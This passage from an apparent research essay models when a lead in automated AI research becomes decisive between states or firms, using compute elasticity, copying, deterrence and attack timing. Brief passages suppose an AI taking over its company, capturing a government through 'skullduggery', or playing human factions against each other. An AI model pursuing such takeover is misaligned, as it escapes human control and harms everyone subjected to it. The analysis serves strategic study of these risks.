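- *Copying.* Followers can imitate what the leader has to discover. Davidson finds this objection the hardest to answer.
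- *Precedent.* If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of a bloc might foresee this and refuse. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Davidson expects a lot of copying because AI supplies thinking, while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the leading country. American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories, for example, and the new robots would then be in Germany. A leader that refused such business would lose revenue, perhaps to a Chinese competitor. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of allies extending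 today's chip export controls is most likely to make that effort.

In a discussion thread titled *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as normal, a product may be obsolete before foreign engineers finish reverse-engineering it. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too. They then agreed that the size of the gap matters. Davidson estimated that during a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lag could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, and he accepted that copying might then be too slow.

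A millionfold gap requires a weak or absent compute bottleneck. With σ at 0.71, the same six months gives a peak ratio of about 4.6, and the follower's AI could copy competently. Davidson also expects the follower's AI to become almost as good as the leader's once software progress tapers off, while factories and robots may take many more years to multiply. Kokotajlo thinks the industrial growth would overlap with the software progress and could give the leader more than half of useful world output before the follower caught up. Neither has data on how fast an automated industry could double.

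Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about suppliers. Davidson thinks a company such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent leader to find a way around ASML by buying the company, hiring its staff or stealing its data. ASML's position looks much stronger if the leader's advantage is only fivefold.

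A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take something that others couldn't later take back. Davidson's example is space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep a dominant share of resources after its technology stopped improving and others caught up. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of the new resources.

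### Conquests and lost leads

Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, and their conquests are often cited as evidence that a small technical advantage can be decisive. But steel and horses can't explain these victories alone. If 300 men beat 30,000 in open battle, they would have to be 10,000 times as good under Lanchester's square law, or 100 times as good under his linear law. Participants in KatjaGrace's discussion also credit epidemics, the capture of rulers as hostages, and large numbers of local allies who expected to do well under the new order. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could also win by playing human factions against one another. That is a fair answer, but it makes the Spanish cases better evidence that attackers benefit from divided defenders than that they benefit from a capability advantage.

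Some industrial leads, by contrast, have eroded through imitation and diminishing returns. Sytsma's examples include Britain's machinery monopoly and America's dominance in semiconductors. Britain banned exports of its early textile machinery to keep the technology secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Military secrets last somewhat longer. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909.

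In Kokotajlo's example, any great power of 1910 could have conquered most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. A great power's lead was enough to overwhelm countries far behind it, but not those only a few years behind. A leading AI developer's country might be in the same position, with several close rivals and many countries that have no strong AI developer.

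### Rival firms, rival states and late warnings

A firm that is ten times as capable as its rival can take the rival's customers. But if both firms answer to the same government, the leading firm can't lawfully destroy the rival's data centres, and the government can tax it, break it up or nationalise it. Its lead is decisive in Bostrom's sense only if it also holds against the state. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he did not think the same of a company.

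Kokotajlo answers that a company needn't fight the government if it can capture the government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", perhaps after its own AI has taken over the company. Davidson also considers a company that tries to outgrow the world economically. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. Starting with $1 trillion of capital against about $400 trillion elsewhere, it would need nine doublings. That would take nine months if its capital doubled monthly, but Davidson estimated about one doubling a year for the period just after AGI. He calls the scenario unlikely but plausible, and he raised his estimate somewhat after deciding he should have assumed the stronger AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion.

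No higher authority can step in between rival states, but states have armies, allies and sometimes nuclear weapons. Competition within the leading country can help the foreign follower. If two American developers are almost level, each has a reason to sell to German companies before the other does. The national lead then depends as much on whether the government can stop both from selling abroad as on how good their systems are.

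The follower also has to notice what is happening in time to respond. For Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a single AI system wins if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

In one of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, the defence takes 3 and the attack takes 30. Allowing for uncertainty in all three, the chance that one system wins is about 0.3%. Their formula assumes the defender starts work as soon as it can. If it starts 12 units late because it failed to notice the danger, the chance rises to 50%, and at 20 units late it is 97%. A leader can cause this kind of delay by keeping its best systems internal, and a secret attack depends on such a delay.

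The balance between attack and defence also changes with effort. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that in hacking, small investments favour the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the defender has fixed 95. An attacker that finds one flaw at random has a 5% chance that it is unfixed, while one that finds ten has a 42% chance that at least one is. If the defender fixes all 100, both chances fall to zero. A tenfold lead in finding flaws therefore helps most against a follower that has fixed most of its flaws but not all of them.

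### When a tenfold ratio would be enough

Where σ is below 1 and r is 1.2, a leader needs about 6.8 times the follower's research compute to hold a tenfold software ratio indefinitely. Otherwise the ratio is temporary, and the leader has to use it before it fades. It could be decisive in several situations:

- The attack needs only software and computers the leader already has, and the follower's weapons or government depend on systems it can reach.
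- The follower has no nuclear force that would survive a first strike and no ally prepared to use one on its behalf. In a conventional war, it and its allies also have less than about three times the leader's forces, assuming the software lead really does make each weapon ten times as effective.
- The follower learns about the danger after the leader has finished preparing.
- Machines can build more machines without running short of other inputs, and the leader's bloc already has more than half of world output, holds its lead for years and prevents copying.

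A tenfold ratio would probably not be decisive if the leader first had to build thousands of interceptors or new factories, because the follower would have time to catch up or threaten retaliation. It would probably also not be decisive against several close rivals that pool their forces and AI, or against a rival firm that the leader's government also protects.

Because the United States and China both have nuclear missiles on submarines, a tenfold software lead lasting a few months would probably not let either dominate the other, unless the leader used it to develop a reliable way to disable the other's nuclear forces without warning. Against a country with no nuclear weapons, no strong AI developer and no committed ally, the same lead could be decisive within weeks.

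## Finding how low the elasticity must be for a lead to stay non-decisive

A tenfold software lead that lasts a few months would probably not let the United States or China dominate the other, but a smaller lead might be enough against a weaker country. Let D be the largest capability ratio a follower can face without the lead becoming decisive. We can then solve the earlier equations for the largest σ that keeps the gap at or below D.

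Someone thinking about two nuclear powers might set D at 10. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A D closer to 3 suits a reader who shares that worry, while a D of 100 suits someone who thinks only an overwhelming lead matters.

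For the lead to stay non-decisive, the gap must settle below D in the long run and must not rise above D on the way there.

### The long-run condition

If σ is below 1 and neither developer copies the other, the capability ratio tends to $k^r$. It therefore settles below D when

$$k < D^{1/r}$$

The table gives the largest compute advantage that meets this condition.

| D | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
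|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 18 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 320 | 46 | 10 |

For D = 10 and r = 1.2, the leader can have up to 6.8 times the follower's research compute without gaining a decisive lead, provided σ is below 1. Any σ in that range gives the same long-run ratio, whether it is 0.3 or 0.95. At σ = 1, the limit on k drops to 2.2 if a is 0.5. Above 1, any compute advantage becomes decisive at this value of r.

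The change is less abrupt in practice, because a developer with σ just below 1 approaches its long-run ratio slowly. If research at σ = 0.91 kept responding to extra labour as it does just after a 900-fold jump, the limit on k would be about 3.1.

The condition also assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that software can grow explosively with σ below 1 only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of people could then set off an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

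The American compute advantage over China is about tenfold, already above the limit of 6.8 that applies without copying, and would then lead to a long-run ratio of 16. Copying raises the limit to 22 if a follower twice as far behind learns 1.4 times as fast from the same effort (φ = 0.5).

### The temporary peak

The exact value of σ matters for the peak during the head start. Suppose that the two developers have equal compute, that λ is 1 and that software triples every year before automation. Suppose also that the leader's research effort jumps straight to its speed ceiling M on the day it automates. If the follower automates h years later, the ratio on that day is

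$$\left(1+\beta M g h\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad g = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

Setting this equal to D gives the highest tolerable ceiling, and the CES formula turns the ceiling into a value of σ:

$$M_{\max} = \frac{D^{\beta}-1}{\beta g h}, \qquad \sigma_{\max} = \frac{\ln M_{\max}}{\ln M_{\max}-\ln a}$$

With D = 10, r = 1.2 (so β is 0.83), a = 0.5 and a six-month head start, $D^{\beta}$ is 6.8, and the ceiling must be below 5.8 divided by 0.46, or 12.7, for the lead to stay non-decisive. Since ln 12.7 is 2.54 and ln 0.5 is −0.69, σ must be below about 0.79. With a one-year head start, the ceiling must be below 6.3 and σ below about 0.73.

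The table repeats the calculation for other values. Each entry is the highest σ that keeps the peak below D.

| Head start | r | D = 3 | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| | 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6 months | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| | 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| | 2 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 12 months | 0.8 | None | 0.78 | 0.89 |
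| | 1.2 | None | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| | 2 | None | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No σ keeps the lead non-decisive for D = 3 with a one-year head start, because the leader is already three times ahead when it automates. With a head start that long, the ratio can peak slightly before the follower automates, but allowing for this changes no entry by more than 0.01.

The limits lie close together because the ceiling rises steeply with σ. With a six-month head start and r at 1.2, raising σ from 0.79 to 0.87 lifts the ceiling from 12.7 to 99 and the peak from 10 to 100. An error of 0.08 in σ can therefore make an overwhelming lead look tolerable, or the reverse, and nobody has measured σ that precisely.

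Existing estimates fall on both sides of the limits. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for the largest experiments is about 0.74 after adding two standard errors, which is low enough to keep a lead non-decisive with D = 10 and a six-month head start. Their estimates for raw compute are mostly above 1. Davidson writes in a Forethought post on compute bottlenecks that economic estimates of ρ reportedly run from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87. His own range for AI research starts at about 0.83.

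Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 is below every limit in the D = 10 column, but his model leaves out compute for experiments, so the value is weak evidence about this bottleneck.

The returns to research have less effect on the limit for σ. The central estimates that Tadepalli collects from other studies run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Over that range, the limit for D = 10 and six months falls only from 0.82 to 0.75, while the long-run limit on k falls from 16 to 3.4.

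### Why these limits are cautious

The leader cannot reach the ceiling on the first day, because that would take unlimited labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. A roughly thousandfold jump in labour is therefore plausible, close to the 900-fold jump in Forethought's simulation. The next table compares a leader that goes straight to its ceiling with one whose labour jumps 900-fold and then grows in step with its software. Both have a six-month head start and an r of 1.2.

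| D | Highest σ if the leader reaches the ceiling at once | Highest σ after a 900-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The difference is large when σ is high and small when σ is low, because 900 times the labour is then nearly as good as an unlimited amount. With D at 100, almost any σ below 1 is low enough to keep the lead non-decisive, provided the other inputs are right.

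Even a 900-fold jump takes time to use because of the generation time that Ord describes. Chan and colleagues note that training runs alone can take three months or more. They also calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, three times as long as a six-month head start.

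Copying lowers the peak further. Gan's model includes it, but the peak formula does not. If copying lets the follower automate after three months instead of six, the elasticity limit for D = 10 rises from 0.79 to 0.82.

Finally, the formula counts a lead as decisive even if it passes D for only a day. With σ at 0.83 and a ceiling of 32, the ratio peaks at about 27 and stays above 10 for about five months, mostly before the follower automates. If an attack needs a year of tenfold superiority, σ can be higher without the lead becoming decisive.

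### Changing the other inputs

The baseline for the next table is D = 10, a six-month head start, r = 1.2, a = 0.5, and equal, fixed compute, with the leader going straight to its ceiling. Each row changes only the settings listed in it.

| Change | Highest σ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| The weight on compute (a) is 0.3 | 0.68 |
| The weight on compute is 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Researchers duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.6) | 0.83 |
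| Software improves 1.5-fold a year before automation, and r is 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Software improves tenfold a year before automation, and r is 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Both developers' compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 0.76 |
| The leader doubles its compute on the day it automates | 0.73 |
| The leader gets 6.8 times the follower's compute on that day | 0.47 |
| Experiments get cheaper half as fast as software improves (ψ = 0.5) | 0.73 |
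| Experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves (ψ = 1) | 0.64 |

The weight a is hard to choose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses US National Science Foundation figures in which labour is about 70% of research and development spending, which would make a 0.3. But those figures cover research across the whole economy. The salary estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is for AI developers, so it fits this case better. It gives an a of 0.67, which loosens the limit.

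The limit depends as much on the speed of software progress as on a. Faster progress widens the gap from a six-month head start and implies a higher r. Together, these effects lower the limit from 0.90 to 0.65 over the range of published growth rates.

If compute grows for both developers, the leader does more research during its head start, and the limit falls slightly. It falls further with a one-year head start, from 0.73 to 0.63. The long-run condition on k does not change.

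The row for 6.8 times the compute shows why a lead has to pass both tests to stay non-decisive. With σ at 0.71, a leader with that much compute meets the long-run condition for D = 10, but the ratio first peaks at about 33. Combining unfavourable changes lowers the limit on σ further. If the leader doubles its compute, the compute needed per experiment falls half as fast as software improves, and a is 0.3, σ has to be below about 0.49.

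### Errors to check for

Most estimates of σ come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but the peak depends on what happens after a 900-fold jump. With twice the labour, a σ of 0.79 multiplies research effort by 1.39 and a σ of 1 multiplies it by 1.41, a difference too small to detect in almost any dataset. With 900 times the labour, the multipliers are 7.5 and 30.

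The same data count a firm's workers, but AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of only eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. If that guess is right, the gain from quality alone is as large as the whole ceiling at σ = 0.71. Davidson adds that a developer can choose among several ways of improving AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments or designing better ones. It would choose whichever is least limited by compute, so an average σ across all methods would be too low.

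Another mistake is to estimate σ under one definition of compute and apply it to another. Whitfill and Wu's estimate near 0 is for experiments at the scale of the largest models. If the leader needs only smaller experiments, and these take less compute as software improves, the scarce input grows during the head start. At r = 1.2, the long-run limit on k then falls from 6.8 to 2.2 if ψ is 0.5, and there is no safe k if ψ is 1. Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled which definition is right.

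The weight a can change while σ stays the same. At σ = 0.79, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.25 squares the ceiling, raising it from 12.7 to about 160. A change in compute's share of spending would not reliably show a change in a, because when σ is below 1 that share rises as labour becomes plentiful, even if a is constant.

The leader can own at most the chips that the follower lacks, so a follower with at least 13% of the world's research compute keeps k below the limit of 6.8 whatever the leader buys. The follower would need 29% for D = 3 and about 2% for D = 100, again at r = 1.2.

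Finally, D has to be measured in training efficiency, the same unit as the software level. A lead of ten points on the Epoch index is a ratio of about 4.7, and a lead of ten months, with software tripling yearly, is a ratio of 2.5. Forethought's simulation measures software in parallel AI researchers. Software doubles every three months in that unit and every six months in training efficiency, so a tenfold lead in parallel researchers is only a 3.2-fold lead in training efficiency. The limit on σ for that lead is 0.64, not the 0.79 that results from using the tenfold figure as D.

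Forethought's median of 1.2 for the returns to research needs two corrections before it can go into these formulas. It already includes labour's share of 0.5, so the first correction divides by that share, which gives 2.4. The second converts from parallel researchers to training efficiency, which halves it back to 1.2. The corrections happen to cancel, but making only the first would lower the limit on k from 6.8 to 2.6 and the limit on σ from 0.79 to 0.74.
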